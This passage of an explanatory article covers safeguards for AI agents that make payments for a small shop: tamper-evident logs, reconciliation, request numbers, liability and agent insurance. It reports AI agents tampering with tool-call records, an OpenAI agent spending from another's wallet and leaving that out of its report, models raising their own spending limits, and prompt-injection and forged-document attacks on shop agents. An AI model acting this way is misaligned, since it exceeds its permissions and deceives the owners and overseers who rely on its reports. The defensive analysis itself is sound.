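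Suppose the agent makes 500 small payments a month, averaging $18, and 1% are wrong. The five mistakes cost $90. If the owner reviewed every payment in advance at $1 each and caught 90% of the mistakes, she would spend $500 to save $81. She could instead spend ten minutes a week comparing the agent's log with the provider's records, at a cost of about $20 a month. If she then got half the money back, the checks and the remaining losses would cost her about $65 a month.

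Doing nothing would cost only $25 more, but only if the mistakes don't repeat. An agent that orders $30 of useless packaging samples every day wastes $30 if the owner notices the next morning and $210 if she notices after a week. When mistakes repeat, noticing them early usually matters more than repairing the damage well.

### What a log entry holds

To repair a mistake, the owner has to know exactly what the agent did. Suppose a customer received two broken mugs at $18 each and had paid $4 for delivery. A useful log entry for her $40 refund might look like this:

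| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:32:07 UTC |
| Agent and credential | Support agent, restricted key no. 3 |
| Instruction | Standing instruction to refund broken goods; customer's email of 14:20 about order 412 |
| Exact request | Refund 4000 cents of the payment for order 412; request number 412-A |
| Limit in force | $40 per refund and five refunds a day without approval; this is today's second |
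| Provider's reply | Accepted at 14:32:08 |
| Approval | None needed |
| Transaction number | RF-20931 |

A log like this can show why a customer received $360 for an $18 mug. It would show a misplaced digit in the exact request, a retry loop in the timing of the requests, or an instruction that came from a fraudulent email. It should also show whether the agent used a credential that the owner never gave it.

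Each log entry should contain the request itself, because an agent that confuses dollars with cents will probably summarize the amount it intended, not the amount it requested. The entry should name the credential but leave out the secret key, since anyone who read the log could otherwise use the key. It should also include the limit in force at the time, because limits change. If someone raised the refund limit on Monday and lowered it on Tuesday, a reader can see from the entry why a $300 refund went through in between.

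If a refund needs approval, the log entry should record who approved it, when, and the exact request. In the system that Hua and colleagues built, an approval counts only if it came before the action and covers that specific tool call with those details. Software can check such a record much more easily than a customer's "yes, go ahead" somewhere in a long email exchange.

The log must also include requests that the provider or the shop's software declined. If the agent splits a blocked $250 refund into three smaller ones, a log of completed transactions shows only three ordinary refunds. The declined request shows that the agent got around a rule. Declined requests can also expose a fraudster who is trying different amounts, or a limit so low that the agent can't do its job.

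### Keeping the agent out of the log

The agent should not write its own log or be able to edit it. The research organisation METR investigated an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. According to Hua and colleagues, METR found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. Those agents were taking a hacking test, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a shop's agent would do this, but the finding shows that agents can tamper with records they can access.

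Agents' own reports can also mislead. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes six reports that OpenAI published on 16 September 2026, which include cases of models hiding mistakes from users. OpenAI said the reports don't show how often this happens.

The shop's software can write the log without the agent's help, because every tool call passes through that software on its way to the provider. Hua and colleagues record calls at one shared point, so they don't have to change each tool separately. A log made this way misses anything the agent does by another route, such as a browser with its own login. And if a tool can run any command, the log contains the command but not necessarily everything the command did.

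To reveal later changes, the software can link the entries with hashes. Each entry's hash depends on its own contents and on the previous hash. With invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer), three entries might look like this:

| Entry | What the software calculates the hash from | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of $18 | a41c |
| 2 | Refund of $40, and a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | Refund of $18, and 7be0 | 19d5 |

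If someone changes the $40 to $4, the second entry's hash changes, for example to c302, and no longer matches the 7be0 in the log. Replacing 7be0 with c302 breaks the match in the third entry, so the person has to recalculate every later hash.

A program can do that almost instantly, so the owner needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the agent can't reach, such as her accountant's mailbox. She can also use the copy to detect whether anyone has deleted the last few entries, since the shortened chain would have no visible break.

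In Hua and colleagues' variant, the software hashes all the records so far each time it adds one, then signs the hash and sends it to the user. By default, it also publishes a hash on a blockchain every ten records or 30 seconds. This adds less than a tenth of a second to each tool call and costs less than one cent per session, so even a small shop could afford it.

A hash can show that someone altered an entry but can't restore the original, so the owner also needs a backup. A hash also can't show that an entry was false when the software recorded it.

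### Eighteen refunds or twenty

Suppose the agent's weekly report lists 18 refunds of $18, or $324, while the payment company's records show 20, or $360. The owner's software compares the transaction numbers and finds two refunds that the agent didn't report:

| Payment company's record | Agent's report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 refunds, $324 | The same 18 refunds | The records match |
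| $18 to customer A, 40 seconds after an earlier $18 refund | Missing | The agent tried again after a time-out |
| $18 to customer B, who never wrote to the shop | Missing | Unknown |

The owner can ask customer A to return the money, or let the customer keep it, and have the retry problem fixed. The refund to customer B is for the same amount but is more worrying, because customer B hadn't complained. The owner should disable the agent's refund key until she knows why it made that payment.

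Comparing totals can miss errors. Suppose one of the 18 refunds in the agent's report had failed, and the agent had made another refund of the same amount that it didn't report. Both sides would still show 18 refunds and $324. Only comparing transaction numbers would reveal the two errors.

Some differences are harmless. If the shop's week ends at midnight in New York and the payment company counts days in UTC, a refund late on Sunday evening will fall in different weeks in the two sets of records. The software should check the day before and the day after before it reports a mismatch, or the owner will get used to ignoring the warnings.

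Reconciliation also can't show whether a customer deserved a refund. If the agent refunds a mug that arrived intact, its report will still match the payment company's records. To catch such mistakes, the owner has to compare a sample of refunds with the customers' emails and photographs.

### A request number that stops a second payment

The shop could have avoided the second refund to customer A by giving the request a unique number, which programmers call an *idempotency key*. Stripe and many other payment companies accept such numbers. It works like this:

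1. Before sending the refund, the shop's software creates a number, such as 412-A, and saves it.
2. The payment company makes the refund and stores its reply under that number.
3. The reply gets lost. The software has heard nothing, so it sends the same request with the same number.
4. The payment company recognises 412-A and sends back the stored reply without paying again.

Using the same request number for every retry would have limited the loss to $18 in the retry loop that paid $360 for an $18 mug. It also helps after a crash, when the software doesn't know whether a payment went through. The software can safely resend the request under the old number, whereas a new number might cause a second payment.

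The protection fails if each attempt gets a new number, which can easily happen with an agent. After a time-out, the model may produce a new tool call, and software that numbers each tool call separately will treat it as a new refund. The software should tie the number to the customer's complaint. If another mug from the same order is found broken next week, the shop needs a second number, 412-B, or the payment company will send back the old reply and the customer will get no refund for the second mug.

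Payment companies keep these numbers for a limited time, so a very late retry may still pay twice. The numbers also don't prevent duplicate payments across different providers. If the agent gives up on the card refund and sends $18 by bank transfer, the customer may receive both.

### The wallet in the OpenAI test

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was working on a cryptocurrency trading prototype. Its task included installing programs on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Each installation requires a fee in test currency, which has no market value. OpenAI had given the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any account it found, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

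The model paid the fee from someone else's wallet. Its recorded reasoning shows that it considered whether this was ethical and decided that it was, because the funds were worthless and seemed abandoned. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reports that OpenAI concluded a model might rely on its own estimate of the harm instead of the owner's consent.

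The model's final report didn't mention the wallet or the spending. OpenAI discovered both 91 days later, on 25 September. It had expanded its internal monitoring that month, according to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*.

The model's report described a finished task but left out details that were visible in the record of its reasoning and actions. This is a strong argument for keeping such a record outside the agent's control.

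Ordinary reconciliation might have missed this, because the money wasn't OpenAI's and the company's own balances would have looked correct. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that the wallet paid network fees and that nothing moved to another wallet. If 200 mugs arrive and the agent's card shows no payment, somebody else has paid for them, so an owner should look for completed purchases with no matching charge as well as charges with no matching purchase.

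But OpenAI got no benefit from the record until someone examined it. Over 91 days, the agent that orders $30 of packaging samples a day would waste $2,730. If the owner then found a wrong charge from the first day on a card issued through Stripe, she would have only 19 days left of the 110 allowed for disputing it. OpenAI's example weakens the case for later correction, because OpenAI has far more people and software for checking records than a mug shop does.

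OpenAI says its monitoring now covers all traffic and alerts security staff if a model gets live internet access in cases like this. Similarly, the mug shop could run an automatic daily reconciliation and message the owner immediately if the agent pays someone new or has an unusual number of requests declined. These alerts need to be rare, because if she gets 40 a day, she will probably stop reading them, as people do with frequent approval requests.

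### Which payments the shop can reverse

Later correction works only if the shop can recover the money or afford to lose it. *SoK* observes that research on the security of language models often treats finance as just another use and ignores that some transactions are irreversible. Whether the shop can recover a payment usually depends heavily on the payment type, and the details vary by country and contract.

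| Payment | When the shop can usually get money back | When it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The seller charged twice or too much, or never delivered | The seller delivered what the agent ordered |
| Bank transfer | The bank can sometimes recall a duplicate or a wrong amount within a few days | The transfer was instant or a wire, and the recipient won't return it |
| Digital currency | The recipient chooses to send it back | In nearly every other case |
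| Refund to a customer | The refund is still pending, or the customer agrees to pay again | The customer has the money and doesn't reply |
| Advertising charge | The platform finds invalid clicks or a billing error | The ads ran as the agent instructed |

If the agent sends $640 to a fraudulent wholesaler, the owner has a reasonable chance of recovering it if the agent paid by card, but almost no chance if it paid in digital currency. The recipient of Lobstar Wilde's tokens, for example, sold them. An owner who relies on later correction should therefore have the agent pay by card wherever the seller accepts one.

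Getting the money back has drawbacks too. Disputing a charge may annoy a wholesaler that the shop depends on, and the shop has to pay for delivery if it returns 400 surplus mugs. An owner whose time is worth $30 an hour loses $4.50 if she spends 45 minutes recovering an $18 refund. She may do better to write off single mistakes of that size and spend the time fixing their cause.

The table also shows which actions this approach does not suit. If the agent deletes the shop's customer records or moves its savings into digital currency, the owner can use a perfect log to see exactly what she has lost, but not to recover it. Those actions need a limit, a narrower credential or her approval beforehand.

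### Who bears the loss

If the shop can't reverse a payment, the agent's owner will usually bear the loss because, according to Aaron Painter of Nametag in Kiplinger, banks hold customers responsible for what their agents buy. He recommends giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance. If something goes wrong, he advises customers to contact the bank quickly, dispute the charge in writing, withdraw the agent's access and take screenshots of the transactions.

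The agent's developer may owe the shop little. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's business terms and Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Under that cap, a shop that pays $20 a month could claim at most $240, even if the agent had cost it $5,000. Sometimes a company pays out of goodwill. In 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database, and the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund.

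According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that protects customers against an agent's mistaken purchases. Fortune (2026) reported the announcement on 14 April, when relatively few people bought things through agents. In May, American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, which contains the terms, still described the protection as a future feature, so owners should check whether it has started before relying on it.

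The protection covers US credit cards issued by American Express companies. The agent must be registered with American Express and send it a record of what the customer has authorised. Luke Gebb, an executive at the company, told The Paypers that the user approves this structured record, which defines what the agent may do. An American Express interview in This Week in Fintech gives the example of a customer who wants a flight once its price falls below a certain amount. American Express logs that instruction, so it can compare the purchase with it.

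Suppose the owner authorises 200 white mugs for no more than $700, and the agent buys 600. The purchase departs from her instruction, so it appears to qualify for cover from American Express. She first has to try to return the mugs, if the wholesaler allows it. American Express would then cover the full charge and other reasonable costs that the mistake caused directly.

If she had asked for "really nice" mugs and the agent had bought ugly ones, she might get nothing, because American Express gives that phrase as an example of an instruction too subjective to verify. The protection also wouldn't apply if she wrote 2,000 by mistake and approved it, because the agent would have followed its instructions. It covers purchases, not wrong refunds or cancelled subscriptions.

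### Records that don't connect

To win a dispute, the owner has to prove what she told the agent to do. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026, republished by *Fortune*) describes a hypothetical shopper who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from her account, the agent's developer has her instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

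The problem arises partly because the shopper may have given the agent access to her account weeks earlier. The retailer sees a valid login and cannot know that today's task was only to search.

Luitel proposes that the agent's developer turn the user's request into limits that software can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, buy nothing", and ask the user to approve them. The developer then signs the approved limits and gives the task a reference number, which every company involved records in its own log. At checkout, the retailer checks the purchase against the limits and refuses it if it breaks them. If a dispute still arises, an investigator can use the reference number to match the companies' records.

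The signed mandates in AP2 already do some of this. But according to Luitel, AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence. The mug shop should therefore keep its own copy of every instruction and approval at least until the deadline for disputing the payment has passed.

A reference number can also link a customer's activity across companies that otherwise couldn't connect it, so Luitel would make the number short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

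Official standards are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft paper in February 2026 on how agents could prove their identity and authority. Its proposed first project covers agents that work inside an organisation. Later work would have to cover agents that buy from an outside wholesaler, as the mug shop's does.

### Senate bill 5051

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a law that would require better records. Sen. Warner's office (2026) released a draft for comment on 29 June, and he introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. At the start of August, the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) listed the bill as introduced, which is the first step towards a vote and carries no legal force. Luitel still treated it as a proposal on 24 August.

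The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) divides the bill into four parts. Covered platforms would have to let users act through agents, and make it technically possible for registered agents to work there. Agents would owe their users duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity that no contract could waive. The Federal Trade Commission would run a register of companies that provide agents.

None of those four parts determines who pays for a wrong purchase. The bill's official purpose is to promote competition and make it cheaper to switch between online services, so it protects users only indirectly against an agent's mistakes. It would generally require the agents it covers to keep real-time records of what they do for users, and it would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority and keeping auditable records. Luitel points out that the bill would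 not expressly require records that connect across companies, which the shopper with the unwanted shirt needs.

The bill might also not cover the mug shop's suppliers, because a mug wholesaler has far too few customers. According to Tech Policy Press, the June draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers.

### A deposit that pays for broken promises

Hua and colleagues propose a way to compensate users without waiting for a court or a company's goodwill. Under their *verifiable agent insurance*, the company that provides an agent promises that it will follow certain rules and sets aside money to pay users if it breaks them. For the mug shop, a claim might go like this:

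1. The company promises that its support agent will never refund more than $40 without approval. It deposits $5,000 and sets a payout of $200. A program on a blockchain holds the deposit and fixes the terms.
2. As the agent works, software records its tool calls and sends the owner a signed hash after each one.
3. The owner finds a $400 refund that nobody approved. She files a claim and puts down a small bond, which she will lose if the claim fails.
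4. The company has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier. The verifier's software checks the record against the hashes and then against the promise.
5. If the agent broke the promise, the owner receives $200 and her bond. She also wins if the company can't produce a record that matches the hashes, so it gains nothing by losing or altering the evidence.

Hua and colleagues tested how well their software recognised violations in logs from three agent benchmarks. Using the logs that agents normally produce, it detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any, and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of the runs without one. After they changed two of the benchmarks to record more information, such as the customer's consent, in a fixed format, detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms to 7.4%.

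The overall figures combine tests with very different results. The software caught more than 90% of successful prompt injections, where the attacker had a definite goal, such as a transfer to a particular account. In simulated customer service for shops and airlines, the test closest to the mug shop's refunds, it caught only 49 of the 274 runs that contained a violation. With better records, it caught 164, or about 60%.

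So a mug shop with ordinary records would probably have trouble proving most of its claims, and it could improve its chances a good deal by recording approvals and consent separately from the conversation. The exact percentages are less certain because three language models decided which customer service runs contained a violation. Two people checked a sample of 30 of those runs and agreed with the models on 27.

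The payout also depends little on the size of the loss. The owner in the example lost up to $400 and received $200, and she would have received the same for a $4,000 refund. Each promise pays at most once per session, so twenty wrong refunds in one session would get her only one payout. Hua and colleagues haven't worked out how a company should set its payouts or how much it should deposit.

A dishonest company could also make its own agent break a promise, claim the payouts through accounts it controls, and empty the deposit before real customers file claims. Users can check the remaining deposit before each session, but the company could still empty it afterward.

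The insurance covers only violations of rules that software can check, so it would not reimburse the owner for a refund to a customer who lied about a broken mug. When it does pay out, it provides only money. Hua and colleagues mention a similar system, Recourse, in which the company must specify in advance how it will repair the damage. That would be more useful to a shop whose agent had deleted its customer list, if a backup existed.

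## The case for relying on the agent's own judgement

Suppose the mug shop's agent sells 50 mugs for $6 each when they cost the shop $7. No money leaves the account, so no spending limit applies. The agent's credential must let it set prices because that is part of its job. The owner doesn't approve individual sales, and reconciliation finds nothing wrong because the agent's report and the payment company's records both show 50 sales at $6. The shop still loses $50, and it takes in $300 instead of the $900 it would have taken in at the usual price of $18.

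People who would rely mainly on the agent's judgement think that businesses lose more money to ordinary bad deals than to dramatic overspending. They argue that outside controls are poorly suited to stopping these deals. A daily limit of $200, for example, restricts only the amount spent, so it allows a bad order within the limit and can block a good order that exceeds it, such as 300 mugs at half price. They expect a better model, clearer instructions and a few required procedures to prevent more loss than a lower limit would.

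Theft can stay within a wallet's rules. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) simulated a currency exchange that took about 1.8% too much on each trade, while the wallet's rules allowed losses of up to 3%. Nine of ten attacks got through. An unprotected wallet lost between $5,700 and $10,800. A separate $5,000 cap on losses held each theft to less than $4,800, but the thief still took nearly everything the cap allowed.

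### A shop that lost money without breaking a limit

The main evidence for relying on judgement comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which describes how the company and Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the workplace chat service Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and email wholesalers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without Claudius knowing, played the wholesaler.

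Claudius's instructions were to make a profit. They included a starting balance and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below $0. According to TIME, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. The warning did not prevent this because it concerned only running out of money. At that rate, Claudius could have lost money for almost five months before reaching zero.

The sharpest drop came after an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and colleagues joined in. Claudius ordered around 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss because it quoted prices without first finding out what the cubes cost. A limit on order size would have reduced this loss, but Claudius would still have sold each cube too cheaply.

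Claudius also gave in to customers who asked for discounts, often because they complained that someone else had received one. In *Project Vend*, the software developer Willison wondered as soon as he read how the shop worked whether Anthropic's staff could be trusted not to trick Claudius. They talked it into numerous discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube.

Other mistakes lost the shop potential income. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, but Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. The sale would have earned $85, about two-fifths of the shop's loss for the month. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

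Claudius didn't reliably learn from its mistakes. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius, but thought stronger instructions, better business tools and more capable models could fix most of the failures. It suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made Claudius too willing to grant requests.

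### Better tools and required research

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, describes what happened when the company tried those remedies. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic didn't train either model to run a shop, and it added no new defences against manipulation. Most of the other changes addressed a particular weakness:

| Change | Weakness it addressed |
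|---|---|
| Claudius could always see what the shop had paid for an item | It sold stock below cost |
| It had to research the price and delivery time before quoting them | It promised low prices and fast delivery without checking |
| A web browser let it compare suppliers | Its earlier search tool was limited |
| Payment links let it collect money before ordering | Customers could order something and not pay |
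| It had software for tracking customers and orders | It had trouble remembering earlier dealings |

Anthropic counts the required research among the most effective changes. Prices tended to rise and delivery estimates to lengthen, because both became more realistic.

Suppose a cafe asks the mug shop for 40 mugs with its logo. The agent might quote $12 each if it did no research. If it followed the procedure, it would first find that each plain mug costs $7, printing $6 and delivery $2, so it must charge more than $15 per mug to make a profit. Quoting $12 would lose the shop $120 without breaking any spending limit.

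This kind of procedure still restricts the agent, but it comes before the decision and improves that decision, while a spending limit only blocks the result. The owner's software could enforce the procedure by refusing to send a quote until the agent has looked up the cost.

The shop largely stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin, even as it expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results, which shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October.

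The cause of the improvement is harder to identify, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over several months, without a clean break between the two phases. It also added a separate agent to design and sell branded clothing and gifts, and Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. The results support the changes as a whole, but don't show how much a better model would achieve alone.

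Claudius also never had full control of the money, because Anthropic still withheld a payment interface so that the agent would always check with a person before buying anything. That check probably doesn't explain the improvement, since people had also handled the purchases when the shop was losing money, and it didn't cover the prices Claudius charged. But nobody measured how the shop would have done if Claudius had paid suppliers directly, so the best evidence for trusting an agent's judgement comes from a shop where people still had to approve purchases.

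### A supervisor with the same weaknesses

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Seymour set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. In one message, Seymour said that all financial decisions needed its approval and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%. In the same message, it miscalculated the difference between a revenue target of $15,000 and current revenue of $2,649.20 as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

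Seymour seemed to work by the measures Anthropic had wanted to improve. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant losing all the revenue from a sale.

Whether a shop gains from such a change depends on how many refunds and credits it gave before. Anthropic reports the changes but not the starting numbers. Suppose the mug shop gives $3 discounts, and each free mug, refund or credit costs it $18 in revenue:

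| | Before the supervisor | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100, or $300 | 20, or $60 |
| Free mugs | 10, or $180 | 5, or $90 |
| Refunds | 10, or $180 | 30, or $540 |
| Store credits | 10, or $180 | 20, or $360 |
| **Total given away** | **$840** | **$1,050** |

The shop gives away $210 more than before, although its discounts have almost disappeared. If it had started with only five refunds and five credits, the total would have fallen slightly, from $660 to $600. An owner who looked only at discounts would see the same success in both cases.

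A minimum price doesn't prevent this, because a refund leaves the price on the receipt unchanged. Any control that blocks only one way of losing money can shift the loss to another, whether an AI manager or the payment company applies it.

Seymour was also a lenient reviewer. It approved about 89% of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer and refused more than a hundred. Some of those customers may have deserved help, but refunds tripled, so the reviews evidently didn't make the business much stricter. Anthropic acknowledges that the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour.

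Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and so shared many of the same blind spots. Suppose an agent accepts one bad request in five. If an independent reviewer also misses one in five, only one bad request in 25 gets past both. If the reviewer misses exactly the same requests as the agent, the owner pays for the review and one in five still gets through.

For example, an employee offered to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, with the shop paying the difference if the market price was higher. Neither agent objected. Then another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. A limit on payments would not have blocked this commitment either. At a market price of $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140.

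Seymour's record doesn't rule out AI reviewers in general. The separate model in Anthropic's auto mode did far better than the paid testers at blocking dangerous commands. Spotting a dangerous command is probably easier than deciding whether an unhappy customer deserves a refund. A reviewer with one narrow job may also do better than a manager who has to encourage sales as well.

### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

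Anthropic's employees had mostly stopped trying to trick Claudius, so the company let journalists try. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how the machine moved into a newsroom for three weeks in November 2025. Claudius started with a balance of $1,000.

The journalists began with a version of Claudius that ran on the older model, Sonnet 3.7. With only a few people in the chat, it refused to order a PlayStation or cigarettes. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, sent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced two hours of free snacks. A colleague then invented a company rule that required it to stop charging, and Claudius set every price to zero.

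It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. At this stage a person had to approve each purchase, and evidently approved these. But the reviewer was the journalist writing the story, who had less reason to refuse a ridiculous purchase than an owner spending her own money.

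The journalists then tested the newer version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour as its manager. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 without approval. At first it rejected requests for lower prices and special items. Long then presented forged documents in which the company's board suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit activities. Claudius told Seymour that the documents looked fabricated, and Seymour demanded confirmation from a board member. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

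The $80 limit couldn't have prevented this, because setting a price to zero isn't an order. The episode therefore supports the claim that spending limits miss many losses. But the agents' judgement failed too, even though they had recognised the fraud. The simplest protection would have been a rule in the checkout software that rejected any price below cost.

The Wall Street Journal reports two possible reasons for the failure. Anthropic and Andon Labs said that the long conversations may have filled the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once, so that it lost track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. A shop using one of those versions might do better, but its agent would also have long conversations with persistent people.

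Newer agents seem harder to fool. Lichtenberg describes a 2026 test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists had Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, buy supplies for a conference. One journalist forged a letter on the hotel's letterhead that named senior staff and told Vendo to treat a request as official. Vendo rejected it. But dozens of simultaneous requests caused Vendo to lose track of several orders, record items as bought when they weren't, and order everything the night before the conference.

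Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told *Fortune* that he doubts people could do much better than the agent now running Anthropic's office machine. He has an interest in saying so, since his company builds these businesses. He also said that agents do better in simpler businesses, and that cafes and stores like Andon Market are messier.

### Twenty tests with a wallet

Ghosh also tested whether agents could resist manipulation while controlling a digital wallet. He gave Claude Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku the same ten tasks, for a total of 20 episodes. Six of the tasks contained a prompt injection. A separate program, the guard, checked each transaction before signing it.

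| Trap | Claude Opus | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| A forged invoice | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| A fake currency exchange | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| An extra "fee" payable to the attacker | Made the trade without paying the fee | Declined the whole task |
| Free tokens whose claim process would drain the wallet | Declined | Tried to follow it, but a safety filter stopped the attempt |
| A request to hand over ownership of the wallet's savings | Declined | Tried to follow it, but a safety filter stopped the attempt |
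| A fake service for moving funds to another blockchain | Proposed the deposit, which the guard refused | Proposed the deposit, which the guard refused |

The agent's judgement therefore stopped eight of the 12 traps, as supporters of relying on it would expect, but the wallet would have been in danger without the other protections. Opus avoided five traps and Haiku three. Haiku avoided one of its three by abandoning the trade its user had asked for, which was safe but not very helpful to the user.

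Both models fell for the fake transfer service because a deposit there looks the same as a deposit to a real one. The guard blocked it because money would leave the wallet and nothing of equal value would come back. It would also block a deposit to a real transfer service unless the owner had already approved that service. Supporters of judgement complain about this bluntness, but here it prevented a loss that neither model recognised.

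Ghosh told the agents truthfully that they were working in a local research testbed, and he notes that this may have made them more careful than they would be with real money. Each model met each trap only once, so the results don't show how often it would repeat its choice. The evidence for Haiku's two blocked attempts is the agent's own report.

### The same goods at different prices

The results of buying and selling also depend on the model, even when nobody is attacking it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each gave an agent a $100 budget and let it trade their belongings without approving individual deals. The agents agreed on 186 trades worth just over $4,000 in the real version of the market. Anthropic also ran three simulated versions, two of which randomly assigned each person Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

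Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. It sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Across items that sold more than once, Opus earned about $2.68 more as a seller and paid about $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences matter. None of them would trigger a spending limit, because the weaker agent's deals were ordinary purchases and sales at slightly worse prices.

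The owners barely noticed the difference, rating the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the mixed markets, 11 preferred Haiku's results. An operator who judges an agent by whether its deals seem reasonable could therefore lose money for a long time without suspecting it.

Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices once the analysis accounted for the seller's asking price. This weakens the claim that better instructions prevent losses, at least when the instructions only describe an attitude. Claudius improved when its instructions required a specific step, such as looking up a cost, so telling the mug shop's agent to find the supplier's price before it quotes is likely to help more than telling it to be a tough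 negotiator.

Good judgement also needs information. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had correctly worked out what he liked, but it had only a short interview with him and no way to consult him afterwards. A $100 budget couldn't prevent this purchase, and a smarter model might have made it too. If the agent had been able to ask, he could have told it that he already owned that snowboard.

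### How much an owner can leave to judgement

An owner can rely on an agent's judgement more safely when each mistake is small and she can measure the average result. Suppose the agent sets the price for 500 mug sales a month, and better research raises its average profit by 40 cents a sale. The shop then earns an extra $200 a month, even if a few prices are still wrong. Lowering the agent's purchase limit from $50 to $40 would not increase the profit on those sales.

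An average is much less useful for judging the risk of a rare, expensive failure, particularly if someone is trying to cause it. If a persuasive message has a 2% chance of changing the agent's decision, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 140 messages works is 1 − 0.98^140, or about 94%. Real messages aren't independent, but a customer can keep trying until something works. A payment company's $50 limit will block an $80 refund on every attempt, including the 140th.

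The agent's judgement can also change even if the owner has made no decision about risk. If she switches to a cheaper model to save $30 a month, the shop's limits stay the same, but its agent may become easier to trick. Even one model can behave differently from one run to the next, and nine of ten models in the Cornell Tech and Yale study raised their own spending limit at least once. A good month with one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, and before switching, the owner should repeat her tests and lower the limits for a while.

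For the mug shop, this would mean letting the agent choose designs, compare wholesalers and set prices, as long as its software rejects any price below cost. The owner could raise the $200 daily limit as the agent's record improves, especially before Christmas, when a blocked order costs more. A few good months wouldn't justify removing the limit altogether, since the two newsroom agents also did well until someone showed them forged board papers.

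## Does behaviour in test mode predict behaviour with real money?

Suppose the mug shop's agent has issued 300 refunds in the sandbox without a mistake. Supporters of testing would treat this record as a reason to let the agent refund real customers, and later to raise its limits. Critics consider it weak evidence because real customers may try to get more than the shop owes them, and real mistakes cost money. The agent may also behave differently outside the sandbox if it noticed that it was being tested.

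Even if none of this changed, 300 correct refunds would prove less than most people would guess.

### How much a clean record proves

If an agent gets a share p of its refunds wrong, the chance that it gets n refunds in a row right is (1 − p)^n. An agent with a 1% error rate still has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting 300 refunds in a row right.

When an agent completes n test runs without an error, statisticians often set a 95% upper bound on its error rate. This is the rate p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance, and they treat any higher rate as unlikely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately p = 3/n.

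After 300 correct refunds, the true error rate may still be 1%. A retailer that makes 2,000 refunds of $40 a month should be prepared for up to 20 errors a month on average, or $800 in refunds.

| Correct test refunds in a row | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 2,000 refunds | Cost at $40 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 | $8,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 | $800 |
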